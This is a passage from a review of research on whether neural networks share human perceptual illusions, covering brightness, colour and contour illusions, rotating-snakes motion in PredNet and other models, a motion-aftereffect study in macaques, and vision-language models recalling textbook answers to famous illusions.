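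Golan and colleagues also replaced words in natural sentences so that one model's estimate of the sentence's probability fell while another's did not. If the second model's estimates matched people's judgments, people should have chosen the altered version at least half the time. For all nine models, people usually chose the natural version. When two altered sentences were compared, GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the second. These models are now old. The result also shows much less about a model's invariances than matching its activations would, because a sentence's probability is a single number.

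### What a recognition test for text would need

A text version of the metamer recognition test would start with a natural passage and search for a different text that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how closely the activations must match, for example by comparing the match with that between random pairs of passages. They would then show people only the new text and test whether those people understood it as they would the original.

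In a language model, it isn't obvious which activations to match. If the states had to match at every position, the search would mostly return the original text, because the first state depends only on the first token, the second only on the first two, and so on. Matching only the last token's state allows more texts to qualify. But at a middle layer this doesn't ensure the same output, because later layers also use the states at earlier positions. Even at the final layer, it fixes only the prediction of the next token. In an image network, matching a whole stage does ensure the same output.

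The human task is also harder to choose. Naming objects suited the image networks, but language models learn to predict the next token, which people rarely do deliberately. Answering a question about the passage, or picking its meaning from several options, would be closer to why people read. The study would also need a control with the same keywords in random order, since people might guess the topic from a few words.

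Nobody appears to have run such a test. Melamed and colleagues, like Duan and colleagues, relied on language models to judge whether garbled text still worked. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and models' judgements of sentences. The models agreed fairly well with people on the judgements, but less well on which sentences were similar to one another. The study used ordinary sentences rather than ones synthesised to match a model's activations.

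## Brightness, colour and contour illusions in vision networks

An illusion test checks whether a network makes a known human mistake in the same direction as people do. For brightness and colour, this is easiest with networks that output a picture, because researchers can measure the same patch before and after processing.

### Illusions in networks that clean up photographs

Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained three tiny convolutional networks on photographs. Each had one hidden layer of eight 5-by-5-pixel filters. One network learned to remove noise, one to remove blur, and one to correct the colour cast of the lighting.

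They then gave the networks five classic figures. In four of these, targets of the same grey look different to people because of their surroundings. In White's illusion, for example, short grey bars look lighter where they interrupt black stripes than where they interrupt white ones. The fifth figure, the Chevreul illusion, is a row of uniform bands that seem to get lighter or darker near their edges. A network counted as showing an illusion if its output differed in the direction people report.

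The noise-removing and blur-removing networks each showed four of the five greyscale illusions, and the colour-correcting network showed three. Only the blur-removing network showed the Chevreul illusion. In the Dungeon illusion, grey squares seem closer in brightness to the pattern around them. The blur-removing and colour-correcting networks shifted the squares' brightness in the opposite direction.

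The size of the pattern also mattered. People usually experience stronger illusions with finer patterns. Consistent with this, the noise-removing network's Dungeon effect disappeared in grey when the squares were 8 pixels wide or more. But the effect also weakened when the pattern was finer than in the main test, whereas a person's would be expected to get stronger.

### How equal greys come out unequal

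Suppose a unit in a network outputs the brightness at a point minus 0.3 times the average brightness around it. For a grey of 0.5, the output is 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44 on a dark surround of 0.2 and 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.26 on a light surround of 0.8. The same grey therefore produces a higher output on the dark surround, where people also see it as lighter.

Training a network to remove blur can produce this kind of subtraction. Blur mixes light from the surround into each point. If blur turns a centre c on a wide surround s into 0.8c + 0.2s, the network can recover c by multiplying the result by 1.25 and subtracting 0.25s. The same correction applied to an unblurred illusion figure turns a grey of 0.5 into 0.575 on the dark surround and 0.425 on the light one.

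The opposite rule works better for removing noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while random noise differs from pixel to pixel, so averaging a point with its neighbours cancels some of the noise. A unit that outputs 0.8 times the centre plus 0.2 times the surround turns the same grey into 0.44 on the dark surround and 0.56 on the light one. Vision scientists call a shift towards the surround *assimilation* and a shift away from it *contrast*, and people show both, depending on the figure.

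These two rules fit the Dungeon results, where people and the noise-removing network showed assimilation while the blur-removing network showed contrast. They don't explain why the noise-removing network also showed a weak contrast effect on another figure.

### Matching colours as people do in the laboratory

Treating a network's output as the picture it perceives is a convenient assumption, but nothing guarantees that it is right. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore added a test that doesn't need it. They copied an experiment by Ware and Cowan, in which a person looks at a coloured patch on a coloured surround and then adjusts a patch on a neutral background until the two look the same. For a network, a computer searches for the patch that gives the same response:

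t′ = the t* that minimises ‖r(t*, w) − r(t, s)‖

Here t is the original patch, s is its surround, w is the neutral background, and r is the network's response at the patch's position. The answer is a colour in the same units as a person's setting, so the researchers could compare both the size and the direction of the illusion.

For example, on a neutral background of 0.5, the subtracting unit outputs the patch's brightness minus 0.15. The patch must be 0.59 to match the unit's output of 0.44 for the grey on the dark surround, and 0.41 to match its output of 0.26 for the grey on the lighter surround. For the averaging unit, the matches are 0.425 and 0.575, so the illusion is reversed.

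The 2019 study used six networks with two or four hidden layers, trained to remove noise, blur or both, and an existing 17-layer network that removes noise. When Gomez-Villa and colleagues read the smaller networks' outputs as pictures, about 80% of the shifts went in the human direction. In the matching test, however, all six smaller networks showed assimilation where people showed contrast, and the four-layer networks' shifts were about as large as people's. The 17-layer network showed almost no illusion, although a few of its tiny shifts went in the human direction.

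Counting only the direction of a shift also hides large differences in size. In a coloured Dungeon figure, two identical targets had a red value of 0.58. Both networks shifted the targets in the human direction, but the two-layer noise-removing network gave 0.77 for one and 0.27 for the other, while the 17-layer network gave 0.59 and 0.56.

To find out why the smaller networks showed assimilation, the researchers approximated them with a single matrix that multiplies the input pixels. The matrix accounted for about 95% of the networks' response. It separated colour into light–dark, pink–green and yellow–blue components, much as human vision does, and it blurred colour more than brightness. With a plain coloured surround, this blurring mixes the surround's hue into the patch, which is the opposite of the error people make.

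### Are illusions a by-product of natural images?

In both studies, the networks learned only to clean up photographs. The 2018 study concludes that their illusions are by-products of this training, and that human illusions may likewise be a side effect of using limited resources efficiently. Yang and colleagues argue something similar, and add that networks which compress and reconstruct images may develop illusions because of their design.

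Agreement in the direction of an illusion is some evidence of a common cause, because nobody designed the networks to show illusions, but it is weak evidence. One target can only come out lighter or darker than the other, so an arbitrary rule would agree with people on about half of such figures. Different rules can also agree on the same figure. For example, dividing the centre by the surround gives 2.5 for our grey on the dark surround and 0.625 on the light one, so the error has the same sign as with subtraction. The two rules give different results when a brighter lamp doubles every value in the scene, because the subtracting unit's output doubles while the ratio stays the same.

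The direction of the error also depended on details that have little to do with natural images. On the grey Dungeon figure, the blur-removing network matched people when it had two hidden layers, but not when it had one or four. The 17-layer network removed noise with an error of 2%, compared with 10% or 11% for the smaller networks, but had the weakest illusions. This suggests that the illusions come from doing the task with limited resources, and not simply from adapting to natural images. Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that the 17-layer network is so specialised that it leaves noise-free figures almost unchanged. They also doubt that so many layers are a reasonable model of early vision.

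Illusion-like responses can appear in image classifiers as well. A classifier doesn't output a picture, so Sun and Dekel measured distances between its representations of different pictures. They used the Scintillating grid, in which white disks seem partly black to people. As they darkened the disks, the picture's representation in the second-to-last layer first moved away from that of the original and then came closer again, so the network represented white disks as more similar to black disks than to grey ones. This pattern could arise without anything like the human experience if the network responds to how strongly a disk stands out from its background, whether lighter or darker. However, the pattern was rare in control images that cause no illusion, so a general response to strong contrast probably isn't the whole explanation.

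### Contours without an edge

*Illusory contours* are edges that people see where the image has no change in brightness or colour. In an *abutting grating*, one set of parallel lines is shifted by half the line spacing relative to another, and people see a boundary where the two sets meet. In a *Kanizsa square*, people see a square between four disks that each have a quarter cut out.

In *Abutting Grating Illusion*, Fan and Zeng (2022) turned this into a recognition test. They took 160 silhouettes from 16 categories and filled each object with one set of lines and its background with the shifted set, using four line directions and six spacings. They then gave the images to 109 networks that other researchers had already trained.

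Most models scored at or near the 6.25% expected from guessing, and only five exceeded 20% in any condition. One of the five, a ConvNeXt model, named about 71% of the plain silhouettes, close to the human average of 75%, so an inability to recognise silhouettes can't explain its low scores on the gratings. With closely spaced horizontal lines, all three people tested scored above the human average for silhouettes. The human sample was very small and consisted largely of the researchers' colleagues, and participants had unlimited time.

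Three of the five best networks had learned from images distorted by other neural networks, a method called DeepAugment. Some of their early filters responded strongly at the ends of lines, like the *end-stopped* cells that many theories of illusory contours rely on. Fan and Zeng don't know why this training helped.

They conclude that illusory contours are probably not a direct consequence of natural image statistics, though they accept that ImageNet might lack the relevant ones. This limits the by-product argument, but the failures might have another cause. Dense stripes are very unlike the training photographs and might disrupt recognition even if the object had a real outline. Drawing an outline over the same stripes would help separate the two explanations.

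Researchers also disagree about what a failure on Kanizsa figures shows. Baker and colleagues retrained a network's output to tell fat rectangles from thin ones, then tested it on illusory rectangles with added noise. They checked which noise pixels swayed the answer and found no sign that the network used the illusory edges. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim and colleagues (2019) accept that this reveals a difference between the network and people, but they think it is too strong to conclude that networks don't perceive illusory contours, because the method shows which parts of the image affect the answer and not what happens inside the network.

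Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, studied a network with feedback, in which later layers learn to reconstruct the activity of earlier ones. They measured whether the area inside a Kanizsa square was brighter than the background in the network's reconstruction. The two areas are equally bright in the original image, so any brightening comes from the network. The reconstructions showed the illusion. The network had first been trained to reconstruct natural images and then trained further on simple shapes, so natural images alone may not be enough to produce the illusion.

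### A network built to perceive abutting gratings

*A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents ICPNet, a network designed specifically for abutting gratings. It has four stages modelled on areas of the visual cortex, with feedback from each stage to the one before. During training on ordinary handwritten digits, it learned to mark edges as well as name the digit.

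The researchers then tested it on digits made of abutting gratings, where guessing gives about 10% accuracy. It averaged 89% at line spacings of 4, 6, 10 and 14 pixels, but only 46% at 8 pixels and 35% at 12. People in Fan and Zeng's study averaged about 97% at a spacing of 8. The seven standard networks mostly scored near 10%, although one, Swin-B, reached 96% in a single condition and did poorly in all the others. A high score on one kind of grating is not good evidence of a general ability.

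ICPNet's low scores at some spacings, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to an "intrinsic perceptual bias", may have a simpler cause. The lines in the digit are shifted by half the spacing, which is an odd number of pixels at spacings of 6, 10 and 14. At those spacings, if the digit's horizontal lines fall on even rows, the background's lines all fall on odd rows. The network's first block moves its filters two pixels at a time, so it could respond differently to the two sets of lines and separate the digit from the background without detecting a contour. At spacings of 4, 8 and 12, the shift is an even number of pixels, so this difference disappears. This would be a form of aliasing, the distortion that LowpassAlexNet was designed to reduce.

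The step-by-step tests of ICPNet's parts fit this explanation. Adding the first block to a simpler version raised average accuracy from 43% to 98% at a spacing of 6, but lowered it at 4, 8 and 12. But aliasing can't easily explain why learning to mark edges raised accuracy from 26% to 74% at a spacing of 4. Adding feedback connections alone raised accuracy at every spacing, by at most 13 percentage points.

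### Brightness shifts inside diffusion models

Stable Diffusion and other *diffusion models* turn noise into a picture step by step. A method called DDIM inversion runs the process backwards and turns a given picture into noise. Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, stopped this partway and measured the targets of brightness and colour illusions. At step t, the picture has become

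z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where z₀ is the original, ᾱ_t falls from near 1 towards 0, and ε is the model's estimate of the noise. If ε were ordinary random noise, two equal grey patches would stay equal on average. But the model's estimate for a patch also depends on what surrounds it, so the patches can drift apart.

The patches in Stable Diffusion usually drifted in the direction people report. On a set of 22,366 brightness illusions, the model passed 84% of the time after ten steps under the strictest criterion, compared with 37% for the best older model. Passing required only that a marked region become dark enough, so a process that darkened the whole picture could also pass. Under the most lenient criterion, even the part of Stable Diffusion that only compresses and restores images passed 73% of the time.

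The colour illusions are better evidence because the researchers checked regions of these images against the answers expected from people, using three collections made for testing vision-language models. Stable Diffusion agreed with people on 90% to 100% of the images, while two of the small restoration networks from the earlier studies agreed on only 14% to 33%. Those networks had looked fairly human on five chosen figures, but their success evidently didn't extend to a wider range of colour illusions.

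The researchers also had to choose when to stop the inversion. Small targets disappear early, and running it to the end destroys the picture. The theory doesn't determine which step should correspond to human perception.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues then used a diffusion model to make new illusions, which is a harder test because people may not see the illusions the model predicts. They placed two identical patches in each picture and adjusted the scene during generation to make the model's internal representations of the patches more different. Fifteen people judged the patches different in 64% of these pictures, compared with 13% of control pictures made without this adjustment. The model can therefore find surroundings that make identical patches look different to people, but a much simpler rule, such as putting one patch in a light area and the other in a dark one, might do so too. The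 control pictures don't rule this out.

### Human biases in a generator's own loss

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested whether the loss that image generators learn to minimise reflects human judgements of what looks natural. For a diffusion model, this loss is the error in predicting the noise added to a picture. A higher loss should mean the picture is less like those the model learned from.

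The loss for a single picture is a poor guide, because it depends heavily on how complicated the picture is. Across 25 image and video generators, its median correlation with human ratings was between −0.20 and 0.24, depending on the task. Removing a shadow could even lower the loss while making the scene less natural. Fukiage therefore compared each picture with an altered version of itself:

u = L(altered) − L(original)

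h = R(original) − R(altered)

L is the loss averaged over many noise levels and random draws, and R is the average human rating from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (natural). If a generator is sensitive to what looks wrong to people, u and h should rise and fall together.

One set of pictures used the Thatcher illusion. Turning the eyes and mouth of an upright face upside down makes the face look grotesque, but people hardly notice the change when the whole face is upside down. Fukiage made 280 pairs from 140 faces, shown upright and upside down, and collected ratings from 143 people. The other set had 288 pairs of computer-generated scenes in which an object's shadow, reflection or lighting was wrong, and 105 people rated them.

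The generators reproduced the Thatcher illusion. Turning the features upside down changed people's ratings by an average of 2.73 standard deviations for upright faces and 1.09 for inverted ones. The generators' median effects were 2.24 and 0.84, in standard deviations of each generator's own measure. Across all the face pairs, the median correlation between the generators' measures and people's ratings was 0.75, and the best generator reached 0.84. Much of this correlation came from the difference between upright and inverted faces. With that difference removed, the median was 0.41, so the generators tracked people's judgements of individual faces less closely.

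Agreement on the lighting scenes was weaker, with a median correlation of 0.33 and a maximum of 0.64. Still, the generators shared some of people's tolerance for physical errors. People and generators both responded strongly to a wrong shadow when the object was a teapot, whose spout and handle show which way it faces. They responded weakly when the object had no such features, even though a strict check of the physics would flag that shadow too.

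These results support the by-product explanation better than the brightness illusions do, because they compare graded responses across hundreds of pairs rather than only the direction of an error. The effect also doesn't seem to require training on human preferences, since a generator trained only on ImageNet reached a correlation of 0.58 on the faces. But Fukiage tested already trained models that differ in size, design and training data, and notes that people's preferences may have shaped which pictures entered some of the datasets.

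Larger generators responded more strongly to wrong reflections, but their responses agreed no better with human ratings. People strongly disliked reflections whose colour was slightly wrong, but the error barely affected the generators' losses.

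## Motion illusions in networks and in the primate brain

The rotating snakes figure is a still picture of rings that most people see turning. Each ring repeats black, blue, white and yellow patches in that order, which determines which way the ring seems to turn. A version in black, white and two greys works nearly as well. The effect seems to need some change in the light reaching the eye, such as an eye movement, a blink or the sudden appearance of the picture.

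Vision scientists don't agree on what causes the Rotating Snakes illusion. *Rotating Snakes Illusion Reveals Limitations of Visual-Motion Models in Explaining Human Vision* (Rosario, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists several proposals. Some brain cells may respond sooner to high-contrast patches than to low-contrast ones, which would imitate the signal from a moving object. The visual system may misjudge motion during tiny eye movements, or its motion detectors may respond less than proportionally to strong signals. The widening of the pupil when the light changes may also contribute.

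A network has to represent how a picture changes over time to show a motion illusion, whereas it can show a brightness illusion while processing a single picture.

### A network that predicts the next frame

*Predictive coding* is the theory that each region of the cortex constantly predicts the activity of the region below it, the one closer to the eye. The lower region compares this prediction with its actual activity and sends up only the difference, called the prediction error. The brain learns by reducing these errors.

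PredNet, a four-layer network based on this theory, predicts the next frame of a video. In each layer, units with a memory of earlier frames predict the layer's next input. The layer subtracts this prediction from the real input and passes the error upwards. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predicted frames closer to the real ones, so it needs no labels.

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained PredNet on about five hours of video from cameras that people wore on their caps at Disney World. They then gave it 20 identical copies of a still image and had it predict the next three frames, using each prediction as input for the next. To detect motion, they compared pairs of predicted frames with an *optical flow* algorithm, which estimates how far and in which direction each part of a picture has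 moved between frames.

In a first check of the method, PredNet predicted the right direction for videos of a turning propeller after training on 40,000 frames. Its predictions for the rotating snakes began to turn only after about 400,000 frames, in the direction people report. Control images with the same shapes and colours, which look still to people, produced no rotation. In a picture with four rings, PredNet predicted the right direction for the clockwise and counterclockwise rings at the same time. The movement was tiny, averaging 0.081 pixels between two predicted frames, but the control image gave only 0.013.

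Watanabe and colleagues point out that people's experience of the illusion differs from PredNet's predictions. A ring doesn't seem to turn while a person attends to it, so people are very unlikely to see all four rings turn at once, and the apparent speed varies from moment to moment. PredNet also predicted rotation after 20 identical frames, which contained nothing equivalent to an eye movement or a blink.

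### False motion in photographs and paintings

Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, gave one of the trained networks 1,500 still images, 300 each of motion illusions, modern paintings, realistic paintings, photographs of things that can move and photographs of things that can't. Measured with one optical flow algorithm, the average predicted motion was 14 to 20 times as large for the illusions as for the other groups. Measured with another, it was 3 to 7 times as large.

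Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the network accurately separated illusions from other images. But 299 of the 300 illusions were by one designer, Akiyoshi Kitaoka, and most motion illusions have a repeating structure that few photographs share. The network could therefore have responded partly to bold, repeating patterns. Modern paintings were closest to the illusions under both algorithms, which fits this explanation. The control images in the 2018 study are better evidence because they repeat the same patches without causing the illusion.

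The network also predicted motion in a few ordinary pictures that look still to people, including part of a building in a photograph and some columns in a painting. Kobayashi and colleagues cut out these two areas, repeated each one 20 times to form a ring, and showed the rings to five people, including two of the researchers. To measure the illusion, they rotated each ring at various speeds and found the speed at which people were equally likely to answer "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". All five saw both stationary rings turn, at less than one degree per second.

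This is weaker evidence of a successful prediction than it first appears. People saw motion in the same direction as the network's false motion for the building, but in the opposite direction for the columns. Given the finished rings, the network didn't predict consistent rotation for either. The study also included no rings made from areas where the network had predicted no motion, which matters because many repeated, lopsided patterns might seem to drift anyway.

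### Human features that PredNet lacks

*Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*, a page on which the researchers share their trained networks, notes that the 2018 training video repeated frames by mistake. The mistake doesn't explain the illusion, because Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced it with a network trained on corrected video. They then tested whether this network shared other features of the human illusion, and found three differences:

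- **Greys.** The network predicted no rotation for the grey version of the figure, although people see it turn. Ten more networks trained on grey video also failed, so unfamiliarity with grey images isn't the reason.
- **Response times.** In macaques, motion-sensitive cells respond at different times to patches of different contrast. PredNet's units responded immediately to every patch the researchers tried, though the later course of the response differed between colours.
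- **Gradients.** When a bar shades gradually from dark to light, the direction of motion people see depends on the brightness of its ends and not on the background. PredNet predicted motion towards whichever end contrasted more with the background.

PredNet did better on pairs of neighbouring patches. People report slight motion in the same direction for every pair in the figure. The network predicted motion in that direction for three of the four coloured pairs and two of the four grey ones, and no clear motion for the rest.

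But even this agreement disappeared when Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained ten new networks on the same colour video, starting from different random weights. For the full coloured figure, four networks predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite, and five predicted weak motion or no rotation. If the direction were random for each of the five networks that predicted rotation, at least four would match people about 19% of the time. For a related figure, the Fraser–Wilcox illusion, four networks predicted clockwise rotation and four predicted counterclockwise.

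People also differ in how they see some of these figures, so variation among the networks doesn't by itself make them unlike people. But most people agree on the direction of the rotating snakes. The ten networks had the same design, training objective and training video, so these together aren't enough to produce the illusion reliably. Kirubeswaran and Storrs conclude that predictive coding doesn't reliably lead to human-like illusory motion.

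### Motion detectors that make no predictions

A much simpler system can produce the illusion without learning or prediction. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity in Arrays* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) models it with a row of standard motion detectors, each of which compares the brightness of two neighbouring points at two moments. A detector multiplies the earlier brightness at one point by the later brightness at the other, does the same with the points swapped, and subtracts one product from the other. Movement from one point to the other makes one product larger, so the sign of the difference gives the direction.

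Suppose the grey version of the figure suddenly appears on a screen of uniform brightness p. Both earlier values are then p, so each detector outputs p times the difference between two neighbouring patches. The patches run from black (0) to dark grey (g₁), white (1), light grey (g₂) and back to black, and the four outputs add up to

p(0 − g₁) + p(g₁ − 1) + p(1 − g₂) + p(g₂ − 0) = 0

The sum is zero because it includes every patch once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. However, many neurons *saturate*: their output grows more slowly as the input gets stronger. If each detector saturates before the outputs are added, this reduces large differences more than small ones, and the sum can be nonzero.

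For example, if g₁ is 0.05 and g₂ is 0.5, the four differences, without the constant p, are −0.05, −0.95, 0.5 and 0.5. A detector that outputs the square root of each difference, with its sign kept, gives −0.224, −0.975, 0.707 and 0.707. These add up to about 0.22, so the detector signals motion in a still picture. With greys of 0.25 and 0.75, the positive and negative terms still cancel. With greys of 0.5 and 0.95, the sum is about −0.22, so the motion reverses. People do see a weak reverse rotation for some pairs of greys, but the model predicts one as strong as the usual rotation.

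Bach and Atala-Gérard found the same pattern with several saturating functions, and also when the figure jumped sideways, as it does on the retina during an eye movement. Their model is also limited because it assumes that the detectors' spacing matches the width of the patches, ignores colour, and treats an eye movement as an instant jump. The direction of motion in the model also depends on saturation, and it reverses if the detectors' output grows faster as the input gets stronger.

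The model still greatly weakens the case for predictive coding. PredNet's success suggested that prediction causes the illusion, but these detectors produce it without predicting anything, and they do so for greys, where every PredNet failed. Kirubeswaran and Storrs note that the two explanations could both be right, since a brain that evolved to predict might develop detectors of this kind. However, the PredNet result is little evidence for that.

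### Networks that estimate motion

Optical flow networks estimate motion between frames, which might make them more likely than PredNet to show the illusion. *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (Rosario, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten motion-estimation models on the rotating snakes. It imitated eye movements by shifting the picture between frames, and scored each model from 1 for the rotation people report to −1 for the opposite.

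Most of the models correctly detected a ring that was really turning, but scored near zero on the illusion. The exception was Dual, a model inspired by the brain's motion areas, which scored above zero for the grey and blue–yellow figures, most clearly with small shifts, and near zero for the matching control images. But it often predicted the wrong direction for a red–green version that people see turning the same way as the others. In the 2025 version of the study, Dual had also predicted the wrong direction for the blue–yellow figure, so its success seems to depend on details of the picture or the shift.

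Dual has one channel for moving patterns of brightness and another for motion in more complex features, including colour. A recurrent module then combines local signals from across the picture. In *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the model and found that the brightness channel alone couldn't reproduce the rotation. They suggest that the human illusion also depends on more than simple detectors.

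This may not contradict Bach and Atala-Gérard, because their model adds up the signals along the pattern by design, while Dual has to learn how to combine them. Removing parts of Dual also shows only what Dual needs, which is weak evidence about people while the model still gets one of the three colour versions wrong.

### The motion aftereffect in people and monkeys

All these studies compare a network with what people report. Researchers at York University in Toronto also recorded from the brain, in a study published in *Current Biology* in 2026. They used the *motion aftereffect*, in which watching steady motion in one direction makes a still object seem slightly shifted in the opposite direction. The object's image on the retina is the same with or without the earlier motion, so any change in its perceived position must arise in the visual system.

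*The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes an online experiment with 79 people. For 30 seconds, 22 watched stripes drift right and another 22 watched them drift left, while 35 saw no stripes. A picture of an object, such as a bear or a chair, then appeared for a tenth of a second, and participants clicked where its centre had been. The stripe groups watched another three seconds of stripes before each picture.

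People who had watched rightward motion clicked on average 0.20 degrees of visual angle further left than people who had watched no stripes, and those who had watched leftward motion clicked 0.13 degrees further right. The vertical positions of the clicks didn't change. At a viewing distance of 57 centimetres, 0.20 degrees is about 2 millimetres.

The statistical tests compared average positions across 40 pictures, not across people, so a group that happened to click slightly left on every picture would also have produced a significant result. But the two groups' clicks shifted in opposite directions, as the aftereffect predicts, which makes this explanation less likely.

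The researchers recorded from electrodes implanted in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. They fitted a *linear decoder*, a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, to estimate an object's position when no motion had come before it. They then applied the same decoder to responses recorded after the monkeys had watched three seconds of drifting stripes. The decoded position shifted 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion and 0.14 degrees to the right after leftward motion, though the second shift wasn't significant (p = 0.33).

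The two shifts differ in the direction the aftereffect predicts, but one is much larger than the other. They could reflect opposite shifts of about 0.42 degrees in the two conditions plus a leftward drift of about 0.29 degrees in both, regardless of the direction of motion. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a central point, so the experiment doesn't show what they saw. Yakubovskaya and colleagues infer from the shifts' similarity to people's reports that the neurons encode perceived position.

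### Why the networks showed no aftereffect

The study also tested nine networks. Seven process one image at a time, so their output can't depend on what came before, which explains why they showed no aftereffect. The researchers acknowledge this, and therefore added simulated neural fatigue to five of the seven and also tested two networks that process sequences. These were SlowFast, which learned to recognise actions in video, and ConvRNN, a recurrent network that learned to name objects in still photographs.

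The shifts below are the horizontal position after leftward motion minus the position after rightward motion, so a positive number is in the human direction:

| System | Average shift |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex | 0.84° |
| Five image networks with simulated fatigue | −0.0002° to 0.0018° |
| SlowFast | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN | −0.0016° |

The fatigue simulation was unlikely to succeed. Each unit's response faded exponentially, at a rate drawn at random from the range of rates in the monkeys' neurons. In a brain, watching rightward motion mostly tires the cells that respond to it, but in the simulation a unit's rate was unrelated to the motion it responded to, so there was no reason to expect the decoded position to shift in a particular direction. The result does show that a general loss of activity can't explain the aftereffect.

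The two sequence networks are a fairer test, but only SlowFast had learned from moving images. Its shift was in the same direction as people's and seems to have been fairly consistent across pictures, but it was only about 6% as large. Two years earlier, however, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues from the same laboratory had reported in an abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models* (2024), that SlowFast showed a bias similar to the monkeys'. It isn't clear what changed between the two analyses, so SlowFast's result is less secure than the table suggests.

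*Video DNNs do not see motion illusions* (Maechler and Soni, 2025) also supports the later result. It used the double-drift illusion, in which a patch moves across the screen while the stripes inside it drift at right angles to its path. People watching from the corner of the eye see the patch follow a slanted path. If a network represented the motion as people see it, its representation of the illusion should resemble its representation of a patch that really moves along the slanted path. In the video networks tested, the representations followed the physical path at every layer. Blurring the frames to imitate peripheral vision made no difference.

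In another experiment, Yakubovskaya and colleagues did produce the aftereffect in ordinary image networks. They translated the networks' activations into predicted neural responses, applied the change that motion had caused in the monkeys' neurons, and translated the result back into network activations. The decoded positions then shifted in the correct directions. This shows that the networks can represent such a shift, but the shift came from the monkey data.

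### Does human-compatible AI need an aftereffect?

Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), which lists York University as its source, concludes from the study that AI must include dynamic, history-dependent computation to be compatible with people, and that training on such computation is necessary for systems that work safely alongside us. The preprint more cautiously suggests that future networks should link motion and form processing and adjust their responses based on what came before.

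That advice is reasonable for anyone modelling human vision, since a model without the aftereffect is missing something people have. It's much less clear that a system needs the aftereffect to work with people. A robot handing someone a cup needs to know where the cup is. Knowing where the person thinks it is may also help, but the robot could calculate that separately and keep its own estimate accurate. The study didn't test any task that people and AI systems do together, and an error of a few millimetres after staring at moving stripes would rarely matter in such a task.

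Watanabe and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from PredNet. They warned that a network that shares human illusions could make dangerous mistakes in real use and that its users should know this.

A better argument for the York researchers' view is that adaptation may be useful and the aftereffect only a side effect. They suggest that such biases may come from the process that keeps perception stable in a changing world, and they cite earlier work in which adaptation made it easier to tell new stimuli apart from the one just seen. If so, a network with the same kind of adaptation might handle changing scenes better. To test this, researchers would have to build one and compare it with an otherwise identical network without adaptation. The York study didn't do this, and its nine networks included neither PredNet nor Dual, the two that had come closest to the human response to rotating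 snakes.

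## Vision-language models that recall the answer to a famous illusion

Most of the networks in the illusion experiments so far learned only from photographs or video, so any human-like error had to come from how they processed images. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, are easier to test because researchers can ask them which line is longer. But their answers are harder to interpret because the models learn from huge amounts of web data, where the Müller-Lyer figure usually comes with a caption explaining that the two lines are equal.

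A model's answer about the lines in the original figure does not show what it saw. If it answers that the lines are equal, it may have compared them, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated the textbook answer. If it answers that they differ, it may have seen the illusion as people do, or it may have learned from captions that one line looks longer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who built the IllusionBench dataset, write that leading models have already learned the classic illusions.

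### Benchmarks from 2023 and 2024

*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first illusion benchmark that used language, with 100 images based on 16 originals. Larger models tended to answer more like people. The researchers suggested that these models were better at picking up patterns in human-made data, so the resemblance may have come from what people write about illusions.

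*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) included 72 questions about famous illusions and 72 about edited versions. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, recognised and named the illusions, but often gave the textbook answer even when editing had made that answer wrong. Across the whole benchmark, which also covered charts and maps, it answered 68% of questions correctly, but only 38% of a harder group about edited images.

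In *IllusionVQA*, Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid memorised figures by leaving out any image that GPT-4V could describe accurately. On the remaining images, GPT-4V scored 63% and people scored 91%. The filter makes recall less likely, but it also selects images that are hard for GPT-4V, so the gap probably overstates how far the model lagged behind people. On colour illusions, GPT-4V did better than people, scoring 83% to their 61%. The correct answer to these was usually what was physically true, so people lost marks when they saw the illusion, while GPT-4V may have been recalling the explanation.

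### Ullman's look-alikes

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) pairs each of ten famous illusions with a look-alike in which things are just as they appear. The Müller-Lyer look-alike has lines of obviously different lengths, and the look-alike of the ambiguous duck-rabbit drawing shows only a duck. Nine of the ten illusions also have a plain control image to check that a model can answer the basic question. A model that relies on resemblance to famous figures should do well on the illusions and the controls but fail on the look-alikes.

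Ullman tested eight models. The three that recognised real illusions best, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. The other five did too poorly overall for their results on the look-alikes to mean much.

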